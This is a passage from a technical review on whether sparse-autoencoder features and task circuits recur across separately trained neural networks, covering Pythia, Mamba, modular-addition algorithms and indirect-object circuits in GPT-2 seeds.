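examples. For $F = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, this is about $10^{363}$ examples. Real SAEs don't reconstruct their data exactly either. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a language model, though it does show that an overcomplete dictionary can be unique in principle. In practice far fewer examples may do. In a toy problem with 16 features and $k = 3$, the formula asks for 940,800 examples, and a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features after training on 50,000.

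Some of the disagreement may come from the encoder, which has to compute the code in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with an optimisation that searches for a good code for each activation separately. This method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in 16 synthetic settings. On real vision and language models, it made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs. To that extent, the seed dependence reflects a limitation of SAEs and is weak evidence about the network.

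### Does removing a latent have the same effect as removing its match?

The cosine similarity between two latents' decoder columns compares the directions they add, but not when they activate. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the codes (latent activations) of two SAEs can differ even when their dictionaries are fairly stable. The codes matter as much as the directions to anyone who uses a latent to change a model's behaviour.

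Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly, but on image encoders (DINOv2 and SigLIP), which turn pictures into vectors, and not on language models. For each latent, the test subtracts its contribution from the activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. It then does the same with the matched latent from an SAE with another seed, giving a change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

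$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of images. If the match produces exactly half of the original change, for example, the ratio is 0.25 and the pair just passes. Li used five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings, which gave 2,560 matched pairs per setting.

| Setting | Latents | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pass the ablation test | Passes among pairs above 0.7 |
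|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |

No pair passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. Pairs also never passed when Li shuffled the matches at random or when the second SAE had random decoder directions. Two latents therefore seem to need both cosines above 0.7 to have the same effect, but 11 to 41% of the pairs that meet this threshold still fail. Paulo and Belrose define a shared latent in a similar way.

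The reason is easiest to see at the layer where the ablation happens. There, the same ratio can be computed from the two latents' contributions as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder columns, $\rho$ the cosine of the two latents' activations over all positions, and $r$ the relative size of those activations. A pair with $c = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$ would be an excellent match by most criteria, but the ratio is 0.38, so it fails. With $c = 0.7$, the ratio can't fall below 0.51 even if both latents are active on exactly the same inputs. In all three settings, this quick calculation predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs.

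The percentages themselves probably don't carry over to language models. These SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and the ones at DINOv2 layer 6 have 552 latents active at a time, far more than the 32 to 80 in the TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose have released their SAEs, so someone could run the same test on Pythia-160M.

The test also bears on whether seeds only choose different bases for the same features. If so, a weighted combination of the second SAE's latents should be able to replace an unmatched latent from the first. Li fitted such combinations using all the latents of the second SAE. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs with a cosine below 0.7, and at most 11 passed. In these image encoders, at least, the two SAEs differ in more than their choice of basis. Their latents may span the same subspace but be active on different inputs, and no fixed weighting can remove that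 difference.

### The reseeding ceiling

To compare the features of two language models, one first needs to know how well two SAEs of the same model agree. The match rate between SAEs trained on one network from different seeds is the reseeding ceiling, since two different networks can hardly be expected to agree more than one network agrees with itself. If the ceiling is 42% and SAEs from two language models share 35% of their latents, the language models account for only a small part of the mismatch, because the 35% is five sixths of what was attainable. Against a perfect score of 100%, the same result would look like a large difference between the models. (In McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, "ceiling" means something else, namely how well an SAE reconstructs the activations of its own network.)

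The ceiling applies only to SAEs with the same type, size, sparsity and amount of training, matched by the same criterion. For Pythia-70M with $k = 256$ it is only 3.4%, so a comparison between networks under those conditions would be almost uninformative. The ceiling can also differ between the two networks, so one should measure it for both.

The published ceilings are probably a little too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fed the training data to every SAE in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes matches more likely. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) is an exception because its seed also changed the text samples. Its GPT-2 SAEs were similar for both seeds tried.

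Reappearance probabilities allow a more precise comparison than a single ceiling. If a latent recurs in all 95 reseeded SAEs of one network but in none of another network's, the two networks very likely differ in that feature. If it recurs in only five of the 95, its absence from the other network's SAEs would be expected even if the networks were identical.

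## Do features recur between separately trained language models?

Most features seem to recur. In the cleanest comparison so far, SAE latents from two runs of Pythia-160M match nearly as well as latents from two SAEs trained on the same run. A 2026 study of nine Pythia-70M runs reports even closer agreement between SAEs, but that agreement is too high to be explained by the networks and probably comes from how the SAEs were initialized.

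Decoder columns from two networks aren't directly comparable, because each training run arranges the network's internal space differently. Some researchers instead check whether two latents are active on the same text. Others rotate one network's activations onto the other's before comparing columns.

### Latents that are active on the same text

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in seed, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the MLP activations of each. They matched each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same with the MLP neurons.

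Part of that gap may come from the search, since a maximum over 4,096 candidates tends to be higher than one over each network's 512 neurons. Chance correlations between latents can also be sizeable. *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, a student project at MIT, found about 0.40 in its random baseline, though the median of 0.72 is still well above that.

In a one-layer transformer, one can estimate each latent's direct effect on the score of every token, so the team also correlated these effects between the two networks. The correlations were often low. A latent for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart, but the correlation between their effects was only 0.23. Both latents raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but each also has a small, apparently random effect on thousands of other tokens, which lowers the correlation. In the most extreme case, two latents for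 abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their effects, because each had a large effect on only one token, the full stop.

To give more weight to the tokens that matter, Bricken and colleagues computed an attribution score for latent $i$ at each position $t$:

$$a_i(t) = f_i(t)\, v_{i,\,\text{next}(t)}$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the latent's activation and $v_{i,\text{next}(t)}$ is its effect on the token that actually came next. Correlations between these scores largely agreed with the activation correlations. In this setting, then, latents that are active together also help predict the same tokens. Deeper networks are less simple, because later layers can use the same signal in different ways.

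Some of the low correlations may come from what the team calls feature splitting. With 512 latents, their SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If the other network's SAE divides base64 differently, each of these latents has only a partial counterpart, even though both networks represent base64. Splitting doesn't affect every latent. On a Gemini model, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that about 73% of the directions in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger SAE, and the share was the same for an SAE with another seed.

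The 0.72 also mixes the effect of a new network with that of a new SAE seed.

### The loss from a new network and the loss from a new SAE

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of retraining the model separately from the effect of retraining the sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It mainly compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. As a baseline, it also compares Pythia-160M with a second Pythia-160M trained from different starting weights and with a different data order. Comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the original Pythia-160M gives the reseeding ceiling, which is how well features match when only the SAEs are retrained.

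The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers, for a total of 294,912 latents. They recorded each latent's highest correlation with any latent in any layer of the other model, measured across a million tokens of text. As a chance baseline, they replaced the other model's SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity.

The average best correlation was 0.806 with the reseeded SAEs, 0.725 with the second Pythia run and 0.681 with Mamba. The random baseline averaged less than 0.2. Taking 0.196, the top of its likely range, as the chance level, the second run covers

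$$\frac{0.725 - 0.196}{0.806 - 0.196} \approx 0.87$$

of the distance from chance to the ceiling, and Mamba covers about 0.80. Training the SAE again lowers the average correlation by 0.194 from a perfect score. Training the network again as well lowers it by only another 0.081, so most of the mismatch between the two runs comes from the SAEs.

An average of 87% could mean that 87% of latents match as well as the SAEs allow and the rest match no better than chance, or that all of them match slightly worse than the SAEs allow. If someone reused explanations from one run in another, about one in eight would fail completely in the first case, but all of them would still roughly apply in the second.

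The team repeated the experiment with other SAEs and with larger models:

| Setting | Same run, new SAE | New run | Mamba | New run as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 90% |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.800 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 90% |
| Double the sparsity penalty | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 92% |
| Twice as many latents | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 92% |
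| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 94% |
| Models of 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 96% |

The raw correlations between runs vary from 0.68 to 0.85, but as a share of the ceiling they stay between 90% and 96%. The last column doesn't subtract chance, which would lower its first entry from 90% to 87%. TopK SAEs have the lowest raw correlations, but most of their shortfall also appears between two SAEs of the same network. At 2.8 billion parameters, the "new run" is a version of Pythia labelled v0, which may differ from the standard model in more than its seed. Any other differences would, if anything, lower the match, so the high figure there is encouraging.

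### How the features compare with neurons

In the comparison with Mamba, over 55% of Pythia's latents had a best correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter were above 0.95. Chance is about 0.2, so a correlation of 0.7 is about 0.5 above chance, a threshold that only 1 to 5% of neurons pass between seeds of the same model. The share of latents above 0.7 should be higher between two Pythia runs, since their average correlation is higher. So by roughly the same test, SAE latents recur at least ten times as often as neurons.

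The comparison somewhat favors latents over neurons. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so SAEs at layers 5 and 6 may both have a latent for the same feature, which is then counted twice. By contrast, neurons in different layers are separate units. A fairer count would group the latents that represent one feature before matching them.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how complex each latent was, from a single token to an abstract theme, and found that simpler latents correlated more strongly with their counterparts in the second run. Nearly all latents with a correlation close to 1 were for single tokens, prefixes, punctuation or similar. Latents below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. Correlations also fell with depth in the comparison with Mamba, and later layers have more of the complex latents.

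A low correlation for an abstract latent doesn't necessarily mean that the second network lacks the feature. Two latents may respond to the same theme but be most active on different examples of it. Wang and colleagues say this is why they couldn't identify any feature as specific to one architecture. But complexity and correlation were less strongly related when they reseeded only the SAE, so some of the disagreement on complex features probably comes from the networks.

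For more than 60% of latents, the correlation with Mamba differed by less than 0.05 from the correlation with the second Pythia run. Latents that recur across seeds usually recur in a quite different architecture too.

### Rotating one run onto another

McCann compared directions instead of activity across nine runs of Pythia-70M, which has a 512-dimensional residual stream, using ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents at seven places in the network. The study's three measurements seem hard to reconcile.

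McCann first compared the decoder columns of SAEs from different runs without alignment. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the runs learned almost the same dictionary.

McCann then applied the SAE from one run to the activations of another and measured the explained variance, which is negative when the SAE's reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation. It was negative everywhere from the third layer on, and as low as −2.11.

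McCann fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two runs' activations and applied the same SAE to the second run's rotated activations, which largely restored the reconstruction. McCann also ran the SAE on both runs' activations and correlated each latent's activity on the first run with its activity on the second.

| Measure, as a range over the seven places | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
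| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity between runs | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The failure without rotation is expected, because the SAE's encoder reads its features from directions that represent something else in the other run, but the decoder result is surprising.

### Why a decoder cosine of 0.92 can't come from the networks

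McCann finds that the rotation between two runs looks like one drawn uniformly at random. If so, two SAEs that both found the networks' features should have decoder columns that look unrelated. Suppose the second run's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, $\mathbf{h}_2 = R\,\mathbf{h}_1$. Then an SAE for the first run, with decoder columns $\mathbf{d}_i$, becomes an equally good SAE for the second if we replace each column with $R\,\mathbf{d}_i$ and rotate the encoder too. For columns pointing in all directions, the average cosine between $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $R\,\mathbf{d}_i$ is the trace of $R$ divided by 512, which is 0.0006 by McCann's measurements.

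Best matches come out higher than this, because each column can choose among $M$ = 4,096 candidates. For random directions in $d$ = 512 dimensions, the expected best cosine is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 4096}{512}} \approx 0.18$$

and a closer calculation gives 0.16. *Sparse Autoencoder Universality* measured about 0.15 for its own unrelated SAEs, and never more than 0.20. A cosine of 0.5 should not happen by chance for one latent, let alone for 99% of them.

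McCann's explanation is that the decoder columns match between runs while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But the encoder and decoder work in the same space, so if a run's activations are rotated, the decoder directions that sum to them must be rotated too.

Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same Pythia-160M network had an average matched cosine of only 0.80, which supports the same conclusion. This isn't an exact ceiling for McCann's setup, which uses a different kind of SAE, but SAEs of two different networks in unaligned spaces shouldn't match more closely than two SAEs of the same network.

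The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random dictionary. Decoder columns usually begin as random directions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, sets them at random and rescales each to length 1, and Wang and colleagues do something similar. If a program resets its random number generator to the same seed before training each SAE, every SAE starts with identical columns, even when the SAEs are trained on different networks. This is a conjecture, because McCann doesn't report how the SAEs' seeds were set.

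It would require the columns to have moved very little during training. Let each column end up at an angle $\theta$ from its starting direction, and let the movements in the two SAEs be unrelated. The cosine between the two final columns is then

$$\cos^2\theta$$

For this to be 0.92, $\theta$ has to be about 16 degrees. That is plausible because McCann trained and evaluated the SAEs on only 65,536 tokens (256 passages of 256 tokens), or 16 per latent, whereas Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion.

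An SAE can reconstruct its own network's activations well even if its decoder barely changes during training. Any activation in 512 dimensions is a combination of 4,096 random directions, so the encoder could account for most of the fit. The encoder would then suit one run and fail on another, as McCann observed. Encoders and decoders do diverge in practice. Neel Nanda, who replicated part of *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

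The conjecture is easy to test, and McCann has released the code. One could give every SAE its own seed and see whether the best cosine falls to about 0.16. One could also count how often matching latents have the same index in both SAEs, which should almost never happen unless the two latents began as the same direction. A meaningful decoder comparison would rotate one set of columns with $R$ before matching, use properly trained SAEs, and report the result next to the ceiling for the same SAEs.

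McCann presents the 0.9 figure as the standard evidence for universal features and names *Towards Monosemanticity* among its sources. *Towards Monosemanticity* compares two transformers by activation correlation, which doesn't depend on how either network's space is oriented, and reports a median of 0.72. McCann's criticism of decoder cosine therefore doesn't apply to that comparison.

### What the rotation restores

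An explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99 after rotation does not prove that the two runs share their features, because random noise can score in the same range. As a control, McCann generated noise with the same average and covariances as the activations of a small two-layer transformer trained on matching brackets, then passed it through that model's SAE. The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98 at the internal layers, while rotated activations from other seeds of the same model scored 0.976 to 0.990.

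The noise contains no features and resembles the real activations only in which directions vary most and by how much. So an SAE of this kind can reconstruct almost anything with the right covariances, and the rotation mostly has to line up the directions of large variance. Networks trained from different seeds tend to share those directions, as Kornblith and colleagues argued. The small margin over the noise might reflect shared features, but McCann doesn't report the noise control for Pythia.

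The first token of each passage could also inflate the score. De Varda and colleagues found that, in most of the models they studied, the first token and some final tokens had activations orders of magnitude longer than the rest. They removed these because they inflated the results. If the first of 256 tokens is $k$ times as long as the others, its share of the total squared length is

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2 + 255}$$

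which is 50% at $k = 16$ and 98% at $k = 100$. A rotation that did nothing but line up that one vector could then account for much of the explained variance. McCann's description of the data doesn't mention leaving these tokens out.

The activity correlations are more informative, because each latent counts equally. After rotation, 15 to 51% of latents correlate above 0.5 between runs, with the lowest share just before the output. The reseeding ceiling doesn't apply to these correlations, since the same SAE is used on both networks and two identical networks would have a correlation of 1. The share is lower than Wang and colleagues' results suggest, partly because each latent is compared with a fixed partner instead of its best match among hundreds of thousands. If the SAEs barely trained, many of their latents aren't features, so the range partly reflects how well arbitrary detectors carry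 over between runs and may understate how many real features recur.

McCann also proposes rotating steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, so that a vector built on one run works on another. The Pythia experiments suggest that unrotated vectors transfer poorly, but they don't show that rotation helps. When McCann applied three unrotated vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, they changed the predictions of other runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the run they came from, as one would expect from pushing a network in an arbitrary direction. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's post about the study, lists the improvement from rotating the vectors among its predictions.

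### Is the rotation really random?

In the same post, McCann asks readers to scrutinise, above all, the claim that the rotation between two runs is a uniform random draw. Neither of the two main tests of this claim is sensitive to the most interesting alternative, which is that the runs share some of their coordinates.

The simpler test measures how far the fitted rotation $R$ is from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves everything in place. Expanding the square gives

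$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

For a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions, the trace is close to 0, give or take 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{1024} = 32.00$, give or take 0.03. McCann measured 31.99 on average. But the distance depends only on the trace, so any rotation with a small trace would give a similar result, even if it isn't random.

The other test compares the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations, and the two sets were statistically indistinguishable. However, eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates. If the two runs shared every coordinate exactly but in shuffled order, $R$ would be a shuffle of 512 items. A random shuffle leaves only about one item in place, so its distance from the identity would be about 31.97, and its eigenvalues would also be spread almost evenly around the unit circle. Both tests would therefore give similar results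 for perfectly shared coordinates and for a random rotation.

McCann separately checked whether $R$ was an exact shuffle of the coordinates. The nearest shuffle was 29.6 away from $R$, about the distance expected for a random matrix. This rules out fully shared coordinates but not slightly shared ones, because the distance would shrink by less than 1% if the largest entries of $R$ were all 0.015 larger than expected by chance.

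In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues matched coordinates between networks with and without a random rotation and found slight sharing. They also applied this test to pairs of Pythia runs at five sizes, including 70 million parameters, and at 29 checkpoints. Before training, the average correlation was 0.003 higher without the rotation, which is within the noise. By the end of training, this gap had grown at every size, to between 0.009 and 0.017. It grew most after step 30,000.

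The rotation between two runs isn't quite uniform, but the deviation is tiny compared with the range of possible correlations. De Varda and colleagues suspect that the Adam optimizer causes it. A coordinate of the residual stream that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons might behave like those neurons, and since a few neurons recur between runs, some of that behaviour would recur too. They haven't tested this. In any case, a gap of 0.017 is too small to explain a decoder cosine of 0.92.

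The orientation also changes within a run, but much less. McCann compared step 3,000 of one Pythia-70M run with its final step, 143,000, at one layer. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81. By the formula above, a direction and its rotated image therefore have an average cosine of 0.72, compared with almost exactly 0 between seeds. But an SAE carried from one checkpoint to the other had an explained variance of −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after it. McCann calls this single comparison the most doubtful part of the study. If it holds up, an SAE can stop working on a later checkpoint of the same run, so a failed transfer between two seeds is poor evidence that they learned different features.

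According to the post, the rotation account would be refuted by a pair of large models for which the fitted rotation does no better than no rotation at all. This test is too weak, because the rotation minimises the distance between the two sets of activations and so should improve the reconstruction for almost any pair of networks, including pairs with few features in common. A stricter test would compare the activity correlations after rotation with those for noise of matching covariance, and then with the ceiling from two SAEs of the same run.

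## Do models that differ only in seed solve a task with the same circuit?

Two runs can learn the same features but connect them differently, so checking whether they solve a task in the same way requires finding the circuit in each run and comparing the circuits. Researchers have done this most completely in small networks trained on arithmetic, where they can read the whole algorithm from the weights. More recently, one group did it for a simple language task in five runs of GPT-2 small. In both settings, the runs seem to follow a similar general procedure but implement it with different components.

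### Adding on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, where $p = 12$, 10 + 3 = 1. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe a procedure for this task that uses a matrix to rotate the plane by an angle proportional to the number $a$:

$$\rho_k(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos w_k a & -\sin w_k a \\ \sin w_k a & \cos w_k a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

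The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wrap around the circle. The network computes the sum in three steps:

1. The input weights store a matrix for every number, so the network looks up $\rho_k(a)$ and $\rho_k(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices. Rotating by one angle and then by another is the same as rotating by their sum, so the product is $\rho_k(a+b)$.
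3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights rotate back by $c$ and add up the diagonal entries, which gives the score $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the numbers 10 and 3 map to the angles 300° and 90°. These add up to 390°, which is equivalent to 30°, the angle for 1. The candidate answer 1 gets a score of 2, the neighbouring answer 2 gets 1.73, and the opposite answer 7 gets −2.

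When $p$ is large, one frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. At $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the right answer scores 2 and its neighbour 1.997. At $k = 30$, the two are far apart on the circle, and the neighbour scores −0.19. Networks therefore add the scores from several frequencies, because only the right answer scores high on all of them.

### What the seed chooses

Modular addition with $p = 113$ has 56 different frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found one-layer transformers use between three and eight of them. If two networks each picked five at random, they would share an average of 25/56, or about 0.45.

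When $p$ is prime, no frequency is better than another, because multiplying every number by the same constant modulo $p$ only relabels the inputs and outputs, and it can turn frequency 1 into any other frequency. Which frequencies a network uses therefore depends only on chance factors such as its starting weights.

Other tasks lack this symmetry, and the seed matters differently there. Chughtai and colleagues extended the procedure to any finite group, a set of operations that can be performed in sequence. Their main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In place of rotations, the network can use any representation of the group, which assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices corresponds to performing rearrangements in sequence. This group has six useful representations, with matrices of size 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The smallest, called the sign representation,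 assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number, so it can only narrow the answer down to 60 of the 120 candidates.

The team trained the same one-hidden-layer network with 50 different seeds. Most often a network learned two representations, typically the sign representation and one with 4×4 matrices, but some learned more. The other 4×4 representation and both 5×5 ones appeared less often, and the 6×6 one never did. Networks consistently learned the sign representation first. The seed therefore affects which representations a network learns and how many, but some representations are more likely than others.

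Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where every run has the same features and circuits, from weak universality, where every run follows the same principles but implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They conclude that their results support only the weak form. To check that the procedure recurs, they examined seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each, and found the predicted matrices in the weights and activations every time. In a network they studied in detail, deleting the part of the neurons' activity that carries the product of the 4×4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.8 for random guessing. Deleting the parts that the procedure doesn't need did not hurt performance.

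These tests may not identify the procedure uniquely. McCracken and colleagues report that a later team reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets (subsets that divide the group into equal blocks). They regard this as refuting the claim that one procedure covers all groups. If they are right, networks trained from different seeds may still share a procedure, but the description of that procedure is in doubt.

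### The clock and the pizza

Even for modular addition, networks with circular representations can compute the sum in more than one way. The method above requires the network to multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the Clock. They found that some networks instead average the two points on the circle, which requires no multiplication, and they call this the Pizza. The midpoint is

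$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$. It lies along a line at half the angle that the network needs. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. Networks with ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting score for candidate $c$ is approximately

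$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The second factor is the Clock's score, apart from a constant. The first makes the Pizza less reliable when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. To compute 8 + 2 on a 12-hour face, the Pizza averages two opposite points and gets the centre, so every candidate answer scores 0. For 5 + 4, the first factor is 0.97. Circles at other frequencies compensate, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When the team kept only one circle in a Pizza network for $p = 59$, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

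This dependence on $a - b$ makes it possible to identify a network's algorithm from its outputs. Zhong and colleagues measure how much the correct answer's score varies among inputs with the same $a - b$ and divide this by its variation over all inputs. The ratio was 0.17 in a typical Pizza network and 0.85 in a typical Clock network.

The choice between the two depends mainly on the design of the network. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, so it can supply the multiplication that the Clock needs. The team blended each attention pattern with a constant one:

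$$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J$$

where $M$ is the original pattern and $J$ is a matrix of ones. Networks with low $\alpha$ learned the Pizza and networks with high $\alpha$ learned the Clock, with a sharp boundary between them that moved to higher $\alpha$ in wider networks. Since the team drew $\alpha$ at random for each run, the experiment doesn't isolate the seed. It seems plausible that two seeds could end up on different sides near the boundary, and some networks appear to combine both algorithms.

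Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had circular representations. In the rest, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future work. Claims that all runs learn the same algorithm for modular addition are therefore based partly on a filtered sample.

### Are they one algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of simpler networks all implement one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

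A neuron that responds to a single frequency does something similar but less exact. With a modulus of $n = 67$ and a neuron of frequency 11, moving 6 numbers along takes the neuron through 66/67 of a full turn, since 11 × 6 = 66. It therefore responds nearly equally to numbers that are 6 apart. If the neuron is active, the answer is probably in a set such as $c - 6$, $c$, $c + 6$ and $c + 12$, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies correspond to other sets, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

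This also explains how few frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ random frequencies and adds their scores, the right answer beats every other by at least a fraction $\delta$ of the maximum score, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies suffice at least half the time. Because the required number grows only with the logarithm of $n$, a network can succeed with a small and fairly arbitrary set of frequencies, and that set can vary widely between seeds.

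The seed has less influence in some networks. McCracken and colleagues confirm earlier results that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input representation learn every frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable input representation sharply reduces the number of frequencies learned. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network uses the full set: each neuron contributes a biased score based on its own frequency and phase (the position of its peak), and the errors roughly cancel when summed over enough neurons. Two such networks would learn the same set of frequencies, though a given neuron could have a different frequency in each. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that during training, each neuron settles on one frequency and its output phase becomes the sum of its two input phases. But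 the input phases are spread uniformly at random over the neurons.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes an even more general description. It represents a pair of numbers as two angles, which together give a point on a torus (the surface of a ring). It hypothesises that the Clock and the Pizza compute the same map from the torus to the circle through different intermediate steps.

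The more abstract a description is, the less information it gives about a particular network. The map from two angles to their sum is modular addition written in angles, so any network that solves the task with circular representations has to compute something close to it. The Clock and the Pizza still have different scores and fail on different inputs. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on whether one cares about those differences, and the four levels of universality that Gurnee and colleagues distinguish don't specify how abstract an "algorithm" should be.

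### Finding the missing name

Language models are too large to read in this way, so researchers study one narrow task at a time. A standard example is indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pythia models do this, based on earlier work on GPT-2 small. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the sentence's subject) pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name.

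In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues tested which heads carry the answer in OpenAI's original GPT-2 small and the five Stanford runs with the same architecture.

They used interchange interventions, which copy activations from one prompt to another. The base prompt is the one above, and the donor prompt is identical except that the repeated name is "Mary", so its correct answer is "John". They ran the model on the base prompt, but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads $S$ at the last token with their outputs on the donor prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "John". If replacing two heads reliably changes the answer, those two heads carry enough information to determine it.

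The success rate $\mu_S$ is the share of prompt pairs on which this works, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

The prompts came from 12 sentence templates filled with 149 first names, 16 places and 16 objects. For each model, the team picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. To make sure this search hadn't missed a smaller circuit, they also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs of heads.

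### Five runs of GPT-2 small

The table gives the highest success rate for sets of up to one, two and three heads. Each head's label gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both starting from 0.

| Model | Task accuracy | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
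| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
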